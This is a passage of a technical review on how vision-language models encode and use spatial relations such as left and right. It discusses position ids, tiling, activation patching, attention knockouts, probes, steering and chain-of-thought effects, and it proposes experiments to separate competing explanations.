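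Two other studies find effects of the language model's position ids that don't conflict with the encoder's role. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) shows models the same content in different parts of an image and traces their inconsistent answers to these ids, not the encoder. *MCA-LLaVA* argues that attention fades with distance from the question, so the top of the picture gets less attention when image tokens are in row order. Position ids can thus affect how much weight a region gets without encoding whether it is on the left or the right.

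### Controls for probing, and a test for tiled images

A study that fits position probes to visual tokens should record each object's row, column, place in the sequence and tile, and fit a baseline probe to those numbers alone. Only accuracy above that baseline can count as evidence of a relation. The images should also separate signals that usually agree. For example, in half of the left-right pairs, the object on the right could be slightly higher, so that it enters the language model first. For above and below, a third object placed above both would give each an earlier object to attend to.

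Editing the position signals gives another control. The researchers could fit a probe to normal runs, then apply it after mirroring the encoder's position code, the position ids or the token order, one at a time. The probe's labels would show which signal it depends on, and the model's answers would show whether the model depends on the same one. This test needs off-axis edits and random permutations as baselines.

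Tiling also allows a check that single-tile images don't. If the left object is in one tile, the other object is in the next, and the thumbnail comes last, the left object's tokens can't encode its relation to the other object. A probe that still labels the left object "left of the other object" must be using its coordinate or its tile.

The evidence for tiled models is limited. Under InternVL3-2B's default tiling, mirroring the width ids across the whole image changed 2.8% of left-right answers, and so did mirroring the token order. Mirroring the encoder's code inside every tile and the thumbnail changed 86.2%. But when Cui, Yang and colleagues split images into two tiles without a thumbnail, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%. The swap roughly halved the odds the model gave the right answer. The language model therefore makes some use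 of tile order when it has no thumbnail of the whole image.

The thumbnail may be what makes tile order unnecessary by default, but the existing edits change the thumbnail and the tiles together. A decisive test would put the target in column 12 of the left tile and the reference in column 3 of the right tile, and change one signal at a time. The correct answer is "left", and each possible source predicts a different pattern:

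| Edit | Thumbnail decides | Tile order decides | Columns within the tiles decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | left | right |
| Mirror the encoder's code in the thumbnail only | right | left | right |
| Exchange the two tiles in the sequence | left | right | right |
| Mirror the encoder's code in the two tiles only | left | left | left |

To separate token order from numbering, the exchange should be run once with the tiles trading places in the sequence but keeping their ids, and once with only the ids swapped. Running the same test on LLaVA-NeXT, where a step across the seam is only one place, would show whether the 241-place jump itself causes difficulty.

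## Whether the answer is read from image tokens or from the words of the question

In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging strips changed the answer at every layer up to about 24 of 28, which suggests that the model still reads the layout from the image tokens shortly before it answers. In the mirror-swap experiment, the image tokens lost their influence after the middle layers, and the words for the two objects had an effect only in a narrow band of those middle layers. Salazar and colleagues describe two possible routes, a direct pathway in which the final token attends to the image tokens, and a text-mediated pathway in which visual information first passes to the words of the question and the final token then attends to those words.

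### Origin and route

Changing the image tokens at the language model's input can show where the layout originates, but not which tokens carry it to the final token. Even if the vision encoder supplies the whole layout and spreads it across all the image tokens, the question's words could pick it up in the middle layers, and the final token could read it from those words. Changing the image tokens would then change the answer, just as it would if the final token read them directly.

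Song and colleagues found signs of this sequence in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They swapped the locations of coloured shapes in drawings and found that patching worked best at the image tokens in early to middle layers, at the object names in middle layers and at the final token in late layers. When they patched in image tokens from the swapped drawing, the difference between the locations held at the two object names in later layers moved toward its value for the swapped image in all three models.

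Patching only the objects and their strips moved this difference 51%, 45% and 38% as far as patching all the image tokens did, but changed far fewer answers. Perhaps the answer changes only when the difference changes sign, so a partial shift often leaves the answer the same. The experiment doesn't prove that the answer passed through the object names, because the same patch also changed what the final token could read directly from the image.

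The sequence also appears without an image. When Song and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description, patching the object names in the description switched the model to the other answer in up to about 95% of pairs in the vision-language models and 73% in their text-only counterparts. The effect then moved to the object names in the question and finally to the last token. Passing locations through the question's words may therefore be a general feature of language models rather than specific to images.

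Cui, Yang and colleagues think their evidence for the encoder's position code is compatible with the answer being read from the words of the question, but they have not tested the whole path from the code to the answer.

### Patching the words in Qwen3-VL

Salazar and colleagues compared the routes by asking Qwen3-VL-4B three kinds of question:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
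- Localization: "Where is the star in the image?"
- Relations: "Where is the star in relation to the circle?"

Their drawings show a shape at the top, bottom, left or right of the picture, and those for relation questions always have a second shape in the centre. They also used photographs from What'sUp, COCO, Visual Genome and Visual Spatial Reasoning. They mirrored these for the localization and relation questions, and paired photographs of different objects for the recognition questions.

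The question was the same for both images in a pair. The researchers patched in the second image's hidden states for either all the image tokens, all the words of the question or the final token. In one version, they replaced the words' states at every layer. The words then carried information from the second image throughout, while the image tokens still showed the original. The answer revealed which of the two the final token relied on:

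| Question | Drawings: answers that followed the words | Photographs: answers that followed the words |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localization | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| Recognition | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All other answers followed the image tokens. Patching one layer at a time gave consistent results. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the words and then to the final token, and replacing the image tokens no longer changed the answer once the information had reached the words. For recognition, replacing the image tokens still changed the answer into the late layers, while replacing the words had no effect at any layer.

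The result for relations held in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, only 20.5% of answers followed the image tokens on drawings and 1.3% on photographs. In the 32B model, the shares were 0% and 0.9%. Rewording the question made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B showed the same overall pattern for relations, but the effects were weaker.

These patches covered every word of the prompt, including the instruction to answer with a single word. By the time it processes that instruction, the model may already have worked out "left", and the final token would only need to copy it. The results therefore support the idea that the answer passes through the text, but not the narrower claim that each object's name holds its location. The evidence for that claim comes from patching the object names alone, as Kang and colleagues and Song and colleagues did.

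The drawings also show that whether the answer is read from the image tokens or from the words of the question doesn't depend only on what information the answer requires. The second shape is always in the centre, so a star on the left of the picture is also left of the circle, and the star's position is enough to answer both the localization and the relation question. Yet 98% of answers followed the words for one question and none did for the other. The second shape or the wording of the question must have caused this difference.

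The model scored 100% on the localization drawings when the researchers took the highest-scoring of the four directions as its answer. But without that restriction, its first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 drawings.

### Why blocking a route can mislead

Another way to study routes is attention knockout, in which researchers prevent one group of tokens from attending to another. The blocked tokens get zero attention, and the remaining tokens share all of it. Salazar and colleagues blocked each step of the two routes at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

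| Question and images | Final token cannot attend to image | Words cannot attend to image | Final token cannot attend to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Recognition, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

Patching showed that recognition normally relies almost entirely on direct access to the image. The knockouts alone make this access seem unimportant because, when the researchers blocked it, the information apparently reached the final token through the words of the question instead.

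To test whether the question's words hold enough information to answer, the researchers gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the words' states from a run on the real image. The model still identified the object in 100% of the drawings and 81.9% of the photographs, and the relation in 100% and 94.9%. The words' states therefore contain the object's identity, but the model does not use it when it conflicts with the image tokens.

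Salazar and colleagues call this a fallback route and conclude that ablation, which removes or blocks part of a model, shows what the model could do, not what it normally does. They use this to explain a conflict between earlier knockout studies. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) concluded that the final token reads objects directly from the image, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) concluded that the question's words always carry the information. The warning also applies to the order that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found in the language model after removing the encoder's layout, because the removal may have caused the model to use that order.

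Knockout and patching both show that, for relations, the words of the question normally receive information from the image. But the model can partly do without this step. With the words cut off from the image, it still answered 89.5% of relation questions about drawings correctly. On photographs it answered 50.2% correctly, compared with 85.1% normally and 26.4% without the image.

It is less clear why blocking the final token's access to the words lowered accuracy so little. The researchers did not block the special tokens that mark turns in the conversation, so information could have passed through those. The model could also have fallen back on the direct route from the image to the final token. Blocking the final token's access to both the image and the words would help to separate these explanations, because only the special tokens would remain. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same knockout lowered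 accuracy on What'sUp's subset B from 67.4% to 29.2%, so the final token clearly needed the words.

Patching is also limited, because replacing only the words makes them contradict the image tokens, which never happens in ordinary use. The 98% shows that the answer usually follows the words when the two conflict, but both may contribute when they agree.

### Position before relation

Liu, Li and colleagues examined at which layers position and relation become readable. They trained linear probes on 50,000 ImageNet photographs to predict each image token's row and column, then tested the probes on What'sUp. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

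The logit lens gives a model's answer about the relation at an earlier layer by applying the model's own output step to the final token's state there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the accuracy of these answers was near chance in early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97% at the end. Accuracy rose gradually to about 40% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and stayed near chance in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Position was therefore readable in Qwen well before the answer was, so information about the layout could have reached the word tokens in between. But the probes detect where a token is in the image grid, not where the cup is. The logit lens is limited too, because it detects the relation only when the final token holds it in a form that the output step can use. It would miss a relation that the model had already computed at the object names.

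Qwen seems to need only a rough location for each object, part of which comes from the surroundings, rather than an exact outline. When the researchers erased the target's image tokens, the model could rarely draw a box around the target but still got the relation right almost as often as before. When they erased the reference's tokens, the score for locating it fell from 86.6% to 25.6%, while accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. When they also erased a border one token wide, accuracy on the relation fell to 92.8%, compared with 95.1% when they erased the same number of random tokens.

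### The attention heads that carry the relation

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. To find the heads that matter, Liu, Li and colleagues edited the target out of up to 50 photographs per model, then patched in each head's output from the original photograph, one head at a time. They calculated a recovery ratio for each head from the model's loss on the correct answer.

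Only a few heads had a large effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads that mattered most for judging relations were mostly in layers 16 to 20, around the point where the answer becomes readable. Drawing a box and judging a relation depended on largely different heads. The ten strongest heads for each task had two in common in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two in LLaVA-1.5-7B and three in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

In Qwen, the two sets of 50 strongest heads shared only three heads. Its language model has 784 heads (28 in each of 28 layers), so two random sets of 50 would also share about three. The overlap beyond the very strongest heads could therefore be due to chance.

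Because the altered photograph has no target, this method may pick out some heads that restore the answer just by carrying the information that a cup is present. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) avoids this problem by patching between images in which the objects have swapped places or reversed their relation, including What'sUp photographs. The highest recovery for a single head was 1.0 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.32 in Ministral3-3B and 0.26 in InternVL3.5-4B, and most heads had little effect.

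They also tested whether the strongest heads do the job together, using the measure

faithfulness = [*F*(active heads) − *F*(no heads)] / [*F*(all heads) − *F*(no heads)]

where *F* is the average gap between the two answers' logits. If switching off the strongest heads brings this measure close to 0, the model needs them. If it stays close to 1 when only those heads are active, they are sufficient. To switch off a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output. Setting the output to zero, as Liu, Li and colleagues did in a similar test, can put the model in a state that it would never normally reach.

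Stöhr and colleagues conclude that about 1% of the language model's heads drive the answers. That would be about 3 of 272 heads in Gemma, 8 of 832 in Ministral and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL.

Patching single heads in the vision encoder had almost no effect. This is consistent with the evidence that the encoder supplies the layout, because many heads may contribute and replacing one leaves the others unchanged. The experiment can't identify the route by which the layout reaches the answer, because the researchers patched each head at all token positions at once. Patching each head only at the object names, and then only at the final token, would show which step it performs.

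### What probes find along the way

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialProbe*, looked for spatial information at four places in 18 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used computer-generated tabletop scenes and fitted linear probes for left or right, near or far, and above or below. The table gives the average accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Where the information comes from | Score |
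|---|---|
| The objects' visual tokens at the language model's input | 87.7 |
| The same tokens inside the language model | 93.9 |
| The objects' names in the question | 86.1 |
| The final token | 84.5 |
| The models' own answers | 51 |

For questions with two options, a score of 84.5 means the probe was right about 92% of the time, and a score of 51 means the models were right about 76% of the time. On left and right alone, the models' answers were as accurate as the probes'.

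The information is available along both routes, so the probe scores can't show which one the models use. At the first three places, the researchers also give the probe the difference between the two objects' states, so they have already done the comparison. Only the score at the final token is evidence that the model combined the two locations itself.

Yang and colleagues therefore edited the hidden states as well. They changed only the part that distinguishes the possible answers, pushing it toward a different answer. Compared with random edits of the same size, edits at the object names moved 14.8 percentage points more answers to the chosen option for left and right, and 24.4 points more for near and far. For above and below, the edits worked at the objects' image tokens instead, with an effect of about 37 points. Whether the answer is read from image tokens or from the words of the question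 may thus depend on the spatial relation.

The evidence for that difference is limited. The edits changed only the objects' own image tokens, and changing those alone rarely reversed answers in the strip experiments. The rest of the image may still have carried the original left-right layout. The researchers also used the same choice of layers for all 18 models, one for editing image tokens inside the language model and one for editing object names, although the best layer may vary. "Above" refers to the cubes' arrangement in three dimensions, which can differ from their height in the picture.

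In another test, the researchers removed the part of the state that distinguishes the answers by replacing it with its average over all the answers. At each of the four places, this lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points more than a random edit did, averaged over all question types, including those about orientation. The models could probably get the information from other tokens or read it again in a later layer. They may therefore regularly use a place even if removing the information there causes only a small loss, as in the recognition knockouts.

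### Looking up a colour or comparing two places

Salazar and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they asked different kinds of questions. Kang and colleagues asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, which requires comparing two places. In their patching experiments, Cui, Prakash and colleagues mostly asked questions like "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?", which require looking up a colour in the image.

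The colour question doesn't name the square that provides the answer, so that square's location can't be attached to a word for it. This could explain why exchanging strips still works in late layers. By layer 20, the final token of Qwen2-VL-7B encodes which location to read the colour from, but not yet the colour. The model still has to get the colour from the image tokens marked with that location, and after the exchange, the blue square's tokens are marked "left". The answer would therefore change to "blue" even if the model had used the question's words to work out the location.

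For left-right questions, Cui, Prakash and colleagues changed the image tokens only at the language model's input, so their results don't show whether the model reads the answer from the image tokens or from the words of the question.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Salazar and colleagues class the colour question as recognition, but their recognition questions don't involve left or right. They ask about a single shape or something like what a person is holding. Localization in photographs also followed the words of the question, although it doesn't require comparing two named objects.

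Alternatively, the words may matter when the question names the object it is about, because the model can then gather the information in the tokens of that name. This fits the results for the localization photographs and a further result for recognition, where replacing the words began to change answers when the prompt listed the possible shapes. But it doesn't fit the results for the localization drawings, where the question named the shape and the answers still followed the image. Perhaps naming matters only when the image contains more than one object.

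### Experiments that would decide it

Researchers could ask several questions about the same drawings of a red, a green and a blue square, and replace the words' states with those from an image in which the red and blue squares have exchanged places. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good choice, because both groups have tested it. The two explanations differ on the second question:

| Question | If looking up a colour favors the image | If naming the objects favors the words |
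|---|---|---|
| What colour is the square left of the green one? | follows the image | follows the image |
| Which square is left of the green one, the red or the blue? | follows the image | follows the words |
| Is the red square left or right of the green one? | follows the words | follows the words |

The colour question may also use both routes, with the words providing the place and the image providing the colour. To test this, the original could show red, green, blue and yellow squares from left to right, and the second image black, orange, green and white ones. The question would ask for the colour just to the right of the green square, which is blue in the original and white in the second image. After the researchers replace the words' states at every layer, each answer would point to a different source:

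| Answer | Source of the place | Source of the colour |
|---|---|---|
| blue | image tokens | image tokens |
| yellow | words | image tokens |
| white | words | words |

For left-right questions, a single experiment could test both where the layout information comes from and which tokens carry it to the answer. Researchers would mirror the encoder's position code, which normally reverses the answer, while holding the object names' states at their values from an ordinary run. If the original answer returned, the encoder's layout must normally reach the answer through those names. If the answer stayed reversed, other tokens must carry the layout, and they could hold the remaining words and then the special tokens in the same way. This should be less likely than a knockout to trigger a fallback, because the names would keep states that the model normally produces.

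## Why a model can encode the relation and still answer wrongly

Probes can often recover the correct relation from a model that gives the wrong answer, as in Yang and colleagues' tabletop scenes. The encoded location may not influence the answer, the model may confuse the target with the reference, or it may attend to the wrong part of the picture. A model that writes out its reasoning can also go wrong by relying on a false statement it wrote earlier.

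### Locations that don't change the answer

Wang and Xu steered the model's representation of the object's word from one quarter of the picture towards another, adding five times the average difference between the representations for the two quarters. They did this at many layers and measured how much more often the new quarter's letter became the top choice than it did with random vectors.

The effect peaked at about layers 8 to 16 in the 7B and 8B models and mostly at layers 20 to 32 in larger ones. Its peak size ranged from 8.1 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B to 32.5 in Janus-Pro-7B, a DeepSeek model that interprets and generates images. Wang and Xu report almost no effect in the earliest layers and conclude that a location can be present long before it influences the answer.

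However, they did not fit probes to check that the location was present that early. In the mirror-swap experiment, the object words picked up their locations only in the middle layers, so there may have been little location information to use before then. On a second set of photographs, from GQA, steering at layer 4 already had an effect of about 8 points in all four models with full results.

In most of the models, steering the final token began to work at the layers where steering the object's word was losing its effect. In InternVL3-8B, the effect on the GQA photographs peaked at 11.2 points at layer 12 for the object's word and at 45.5 points at layer 20 for the final token. Information about the object's location can therefore influence the answer. Wang and Xu did not compare questions the models got right with those they got wrong, so their results don't show how often errors occur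 because this information fails to influence the answer.

### The effect of "Let's think step by step"

Wang and Xu also varied the instruction after the question. One version asked for only the letter, another ended with "Let's think step by step", and a third told the model to describe where it saw the object and then answer with only the letter. The table gives the largest effect of steering the object's word, in percentage points above random vectors:

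| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Describe where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
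| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

The step-by-step instruction reduced the effect to nearly zero in eight of the ten models, and the instruction to describe the location restored it. Wang and Xu conclude that the object's word can affect the answer during visual description but not during abstract reasoning.

The timing of the measurement may explain much of this difference. Wang and Xu compared the scores for the four letters at the first token after the prompt. A model told to think step by step usually starts a sentence there, but the description prompt ends by asking for a letter. The step-by-step instruction also suppressed the effect in all ten models when the question was about colour, so the cause probably isn't specific to spatial information.

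Steering can also influence the scores without changing any answers. Suppose the four letters score 7, 5, 4 and 4, and steering raises the second score to 5.4. The first letter still has the highest score, so the answer doesn't change. In InternVL3-8B, steering raised the new letter's score by 0.42 more than random vectors did under the step-by-step instruction, compared with 1.85 more when the prompt asked for only the letter.

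Wang and Xu therefore repeated the test in three models after the reasoning, just before each model wrote its answer letter. Steering at layer 16 still raised the new letter's score in all three. In LLaVA-OneVision, it changed answers 12.5 percentage points more often than random vectors did, nearly as large a margin as with the letter-only prompt. The margin was only 1.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in InternVL3-8B steering changed slightly fewer answers than random vectors did. Timing explains most of the apparent block in LLaVA-OneVision, but not in InternVL3-8B.

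They also steered the object's word towards a wrong quarter while the models wrote up to 128 tokens. Under the step-by-step instruction, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 40.6% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 60.8% to 47.8% in InternVL3-14B and from 45.8% to 30.3% in Gemma-3-12B. All three had shown almost no effect at the first token. Part of each drop could come from general disruption, but steering also made the models choose the intended wrong quarter 6 to 12 percentage points more often than random vectors did.

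Janus was the exception. Its accuracy stayed at 50.0% with the letter-only prompt and changed by less than 3 points with the other two. Wang and Xu suggest that it generates answers through a pathway that their vectors don't affect. A simpler explanation is the choice of layer. They steered Janus at layer 16 in this test, and on the GQA photographs the effect in Janus was 31.5 points at layer 12 but only 0.2 at layer 16.

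### Answers that follow the written reasoning

Studies generally find that step-by-step prompts don't improve accuracy on spatial questions. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 datasets in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* and report that these prompts consistently lowered accuracy. They attribute the decline to reasoning that includes visual details suggested by the text but not in the image. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a reliable gain only for questions about orientation.

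Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, found more mixed results in open models. On 2,850 two-option questions, mostly about depth and relative position, short reasoning changed the accuracy of eight models by between −9.2 and +2.5 points, and six clearly lost accuracy. But some questions used drawings in which the nearer shape was always larger, and many models stopped using this cue when they wrote out their reasoning. Without those drawings, only three models clearly lost accuracy and one gained. On 767 questions about everyday photographs, no model's accuracy clearly changed.

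Adding the same amount of neutral text in a separate turn changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. Zhang concludes that the model takes its answer from the relation it has written. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, accuracy on one set of depth questions fell from 78.8% to 70.8%, close to the share of written relations that were correct (71.5%).

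A mirror test shows how little the image matters once the model has written a relation. Zhang used 151 everyday photographs with left-right questions and calculated

image effect = P(original answer | original photograph) − P(original answer | mirrored photograph)

where the original answer is the one that is right for the original photograph. A model that always follows the image scores 100 points, and one that ignores it scores 0. The average over seven models was 69.6 points for direct answers. When Zhang kept each model's own reasoning in place, without its concluding sentence, and changed only the photograph, the average fell to 3.4.

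Following a correct written relation isn't an error in itself, and the mirrored photograph creates a conflict that wouldn't normally occur. The more telling result is that the image corrected none of the 125 cases in which the written relation was already false for the original photograph.

Zhang also sorted 3,014 questions about which of two overlapping shapes was in front, all of which the models had answered correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In 56.6% of them the last relation in the reasoning was false, in 23.8% it was true but the final answer was still wrong, and in the rest the model stated no relation. When the written relation was false, a probe on the relation word still recovered the true depth order with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93% in three models. But steering along the probe's direction brought no net gain, so the models may not use the information in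 that form.

When models wrote a true relation but still answered wrongly, they seemed to confuse the target with the reference. After writing "F is in front of K", models answered the equivalent question "Is K behind F?" incorrectly 29.5% of the time, but only 2.4% of the time when the question repeated the written wording. Most of these failures came from a few models, especially Molmo-7B-D.

The most capable closed models avoid much of this problem. Short reasoning changed the accuracy of six of them by no more than 2 points on a harder set of overlapping shapes. Zhang also swapped in an image that contradicted each model's own correct text. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered according to the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with their internal reasoning turned off, answered according to the text.

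Training may help open models too. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes training that keeps attention on the image during reasoning, and gives an example in which this training corrects "below" to "above". In Zhang's pilot with one model, training on fixed reasoning texts whose right answer depended on the image restored the image's influence on the model's answers about natural photographs.

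### Confusing the target with the reference

A model can encode where the cup and the plate are and still answer as if the question were about the plate when it is about the cup. Song and colleagues studied locations and roles separately in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. When they patched role reversals instead of location swaps, the effect appeared first at the object names and then at the final token.

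To test the locations at the object names, they gave each object the other's spatial ID:

*h* ← *h* + α (ID of the other object's place − ID of its own place)

If the model compares these locations, the answer should reverse although the scene and question stay the same. The researchers did this with drawings of coloured shapes, with written descriptions of the same scenes, and with text-only language models that read the descriptions. The table shows the share of answers that reversed at the best layer:

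| How the model receives the scene | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Written description | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Written description, text-only counterpart | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random vectors of the same length, IDs with shuffled labels and vectors at right angles to the IDs had much weaker effects than the IDs themselves. The models therefore use the locations encoded at the object names, whether they come from an image or from words. Swapping the locations doesn't show how the models determine which object to locate, because each object keeps its role.

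Song and colleagues isolated the roles by comparing the hidden state of the same object's name when it was the target and when it was the reference. They used both target-first and reference-first questions, to separate role from order of mention. If role and order simply add up, the two differences are

target mentioned first: role + order

reference mentioned first: role − order

and their average is the role alone. Averaging over many scenes should also remove whatever is specific to an object, its location or the right answer. The result is the role direction, *d*. Differences from new scenes pointed in much the same direction, so the models mark the roles consistently.

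To test whether the models use this signal, Song and colleagues subtracted *d* from the target's state and added it to the reference's. This lowered the score of the right answer, relative to the role-reversed answer, more than random vectors of the same length did, especially in early to middle layers. At full strength, the edit should turn an average target into an average reference, and vice versa. If *d* were the whole role signal, most answers should reverse. They report only the change in scores, so it isn't clear how often answers reversed.

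They next strengthened the roles by adding *d* to the target and subtracting it from the reference. They chose the layers and strengths on drawings and then tested the method on subset A of What'sUp. The last two columns show consistency:

| Model and input | Accuracy | Role reversal | Location swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, photograph | 82.2% → 84.0% | 70.6% → 73.9% | 66.3% → 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, description | 66.3% → 65.1% | 52.2% → 54.9% | 39.7% → 39.2% |
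| LLaVA-1.6's text-only counterpart | 63.8% → 67.1% | 38.6% → 43.9% | 33.5% → 38.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, photograph | 97.3% → 97.4% | 96.1% → 96.6% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, description | 87.1% → 89.7% | 78.7% → 80.9% | 74.1% → 77.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B's text-only counterpart | 70.8% → 73.2% | 46.9% → 50.3% | 45.3% → 49.7% |
| Pixtral-12B, photograph | 83.5% → 85.0% | 69.1% → 72.3% | 67.3% → 70.5% |
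| Pixtral-12B, description | 77.0% → 81.9% | 57.8% → 65.7% | 54.7% → 64.1% |
| Pixtral-12B's text-only counterpart | 74.5% → 78.7% | 50.0% → 58.8% | 49.6% → 58.0% |

Role-reversal consistency rose in all nine rows, but with photographs the gains were small compared with the remaining failures. LLaVA-1.6 failed 29.4% of role reversals before steering and 26.1% after, a reduction of about one ninth. Either steering corrects role confusion only partly, or most of these errors have another cause. The same settings also raised role-reversal consistency on COCO-spatial, by 0.9 to 3.4 points with photographs.

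The larger gains in most of the text conditions suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the language model, since the descriptions already state the layout. But the method also improved location-swap consistency in most cases, and a location swap leaves the roles unchanged. So steering may strengthen the comparison between the two objects in general, not just correct confusion about which one is the target.

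### Attention on the wrong region

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, examined whether errors are related to where the model attends. They used an object detector to find the two objects and measured how well the final token's attention overlapped with them. At layer 17, the overlap separated correct from incorrect answers on subset A with an AUROC of 0.948, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 95% of the time (chance would be 50%). The relationship was weaker in some other tests, and the researchers attribute this mostly to detector errors.

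Uniformly increasing attention to the whole image lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on subset A from 60.3% to 56.7%. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the final token spreads its attention over the image. They multiplied the attention scores for all image tokens by α before the model converted them into weights. If two patches score 2 and 1, the first normally gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much attention as the second. With α = 2 the ratio rises to 7.4, and with α = 0.5 it falls to 1.6.

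Their ScalingVis method uses one value of α for a whole set of questions. AdaptVis sharpens attention when the model is confident in its answer and spreads it out when the model isn't. The table shows accuracy on single photographs, pairs and sets:

| Model and method | A, single | B, single | A, pair | B, pair | A, set | B, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60.3% | 73.1% | 40.6% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
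| with ScalingVis | 64.5% | 75.2% | 40.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| with AdaptVis | 84.9% | 83.8% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 30.3% | 18.3% |
| with AdaptVis, shared settings | 60.3% | 76.5% | 41.8% | 48.3% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 48.2% | 63.0% | 37.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| with ScalingVis | 97.0% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 48.9% | 54.5% | 15.9% |
| with AdaptVis | 98.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% | 48.9% | 57.0% | 15.9% |

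The large gains on subset A depend on tuning. For the main results, Chen and colleagues chose the settings using a fifth of each subset. When they used the same settings for every subset, LLaVA-1.5's single accuracy on A stayed at 60.3%. On the two-object part of COCO-spatial, AdaptVis raised accuracy by 1.7 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 5.9 in LLaVA-1.6.

The scores for subset A are also inconsistent. If a model gets 98.2% of the photographs right, the 1.8% it gets wrong can affect at most 7.2% of the four-photograph sets, so set accuracy should be at least 92.8%, not 57.0%. The single-photograph scores and the set scores must cover different photographs, perhaps because removing a fifth of the photographs for tuning broke up many sets.

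Better-placed attention may also not be what caused the gains. LLaVA-1.5 was more confident about left and right than about "on" and "under", and sharpening its attention helped with the first pair while spreading it out helped with the second. A rule based on confidence might therefore make some answers more likely without helping the model find the objects. Multiplying only the image scores can also change the total attention on the image. A fair control would redistribute the attention at random by the same amount.

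Later results generally support a weaker link between attention and answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, accuracy was higher when models attended more to the correct option, but even where that attention was highest, accuracy stayed well below the human level of over 80%. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) found no stable rule for using attention maps to correct answers about whether an object is present.

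*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) describes questions that a model answers correctly with two options but incorrectly once a third spatial option is added. The extra word in the prompt caused the error, even though the final token's attention stayed on the same two objects and a linear probe could still recover the true relation.

Salazar and colleagues' knockouts suggest that the final token may not need to attend to the image if the question's word tokens already encode the relation. In such a model, the word tokens' attention would matter instead, and Chen and colleagues did not change it.

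Editing particular attention heads is a more selective approach. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, found that few heads specialise in spatial tasks, and that disabling them lowers accuracy while strengthening them raises it. This shows that the heads contribute to spatial answers, but a head can attend to the right objects and still pass on the wrong information.

### Which errors each cause predicts

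Location swaps and role reversals can separate these causes if researchers combine them. Suppose the cup is left of the plate in the original photograph and right of it in the swapped one, and the model answers questions about both objects in both photographs. In their purest form, the causes predict these answers:

| What the model does | Original, cup | Swapped, cup | Original, plate | Swapped, plate |
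|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | left | right | right | left |
| Makes no use of the locations and defaults to "left" | left | left | left | left |
| Always locates the cup | left | right | left | right |
| Always exchanges target and reference | right | left | left | right |
| Attends wrongly in the original and reverses its layout | right | right | left | left |

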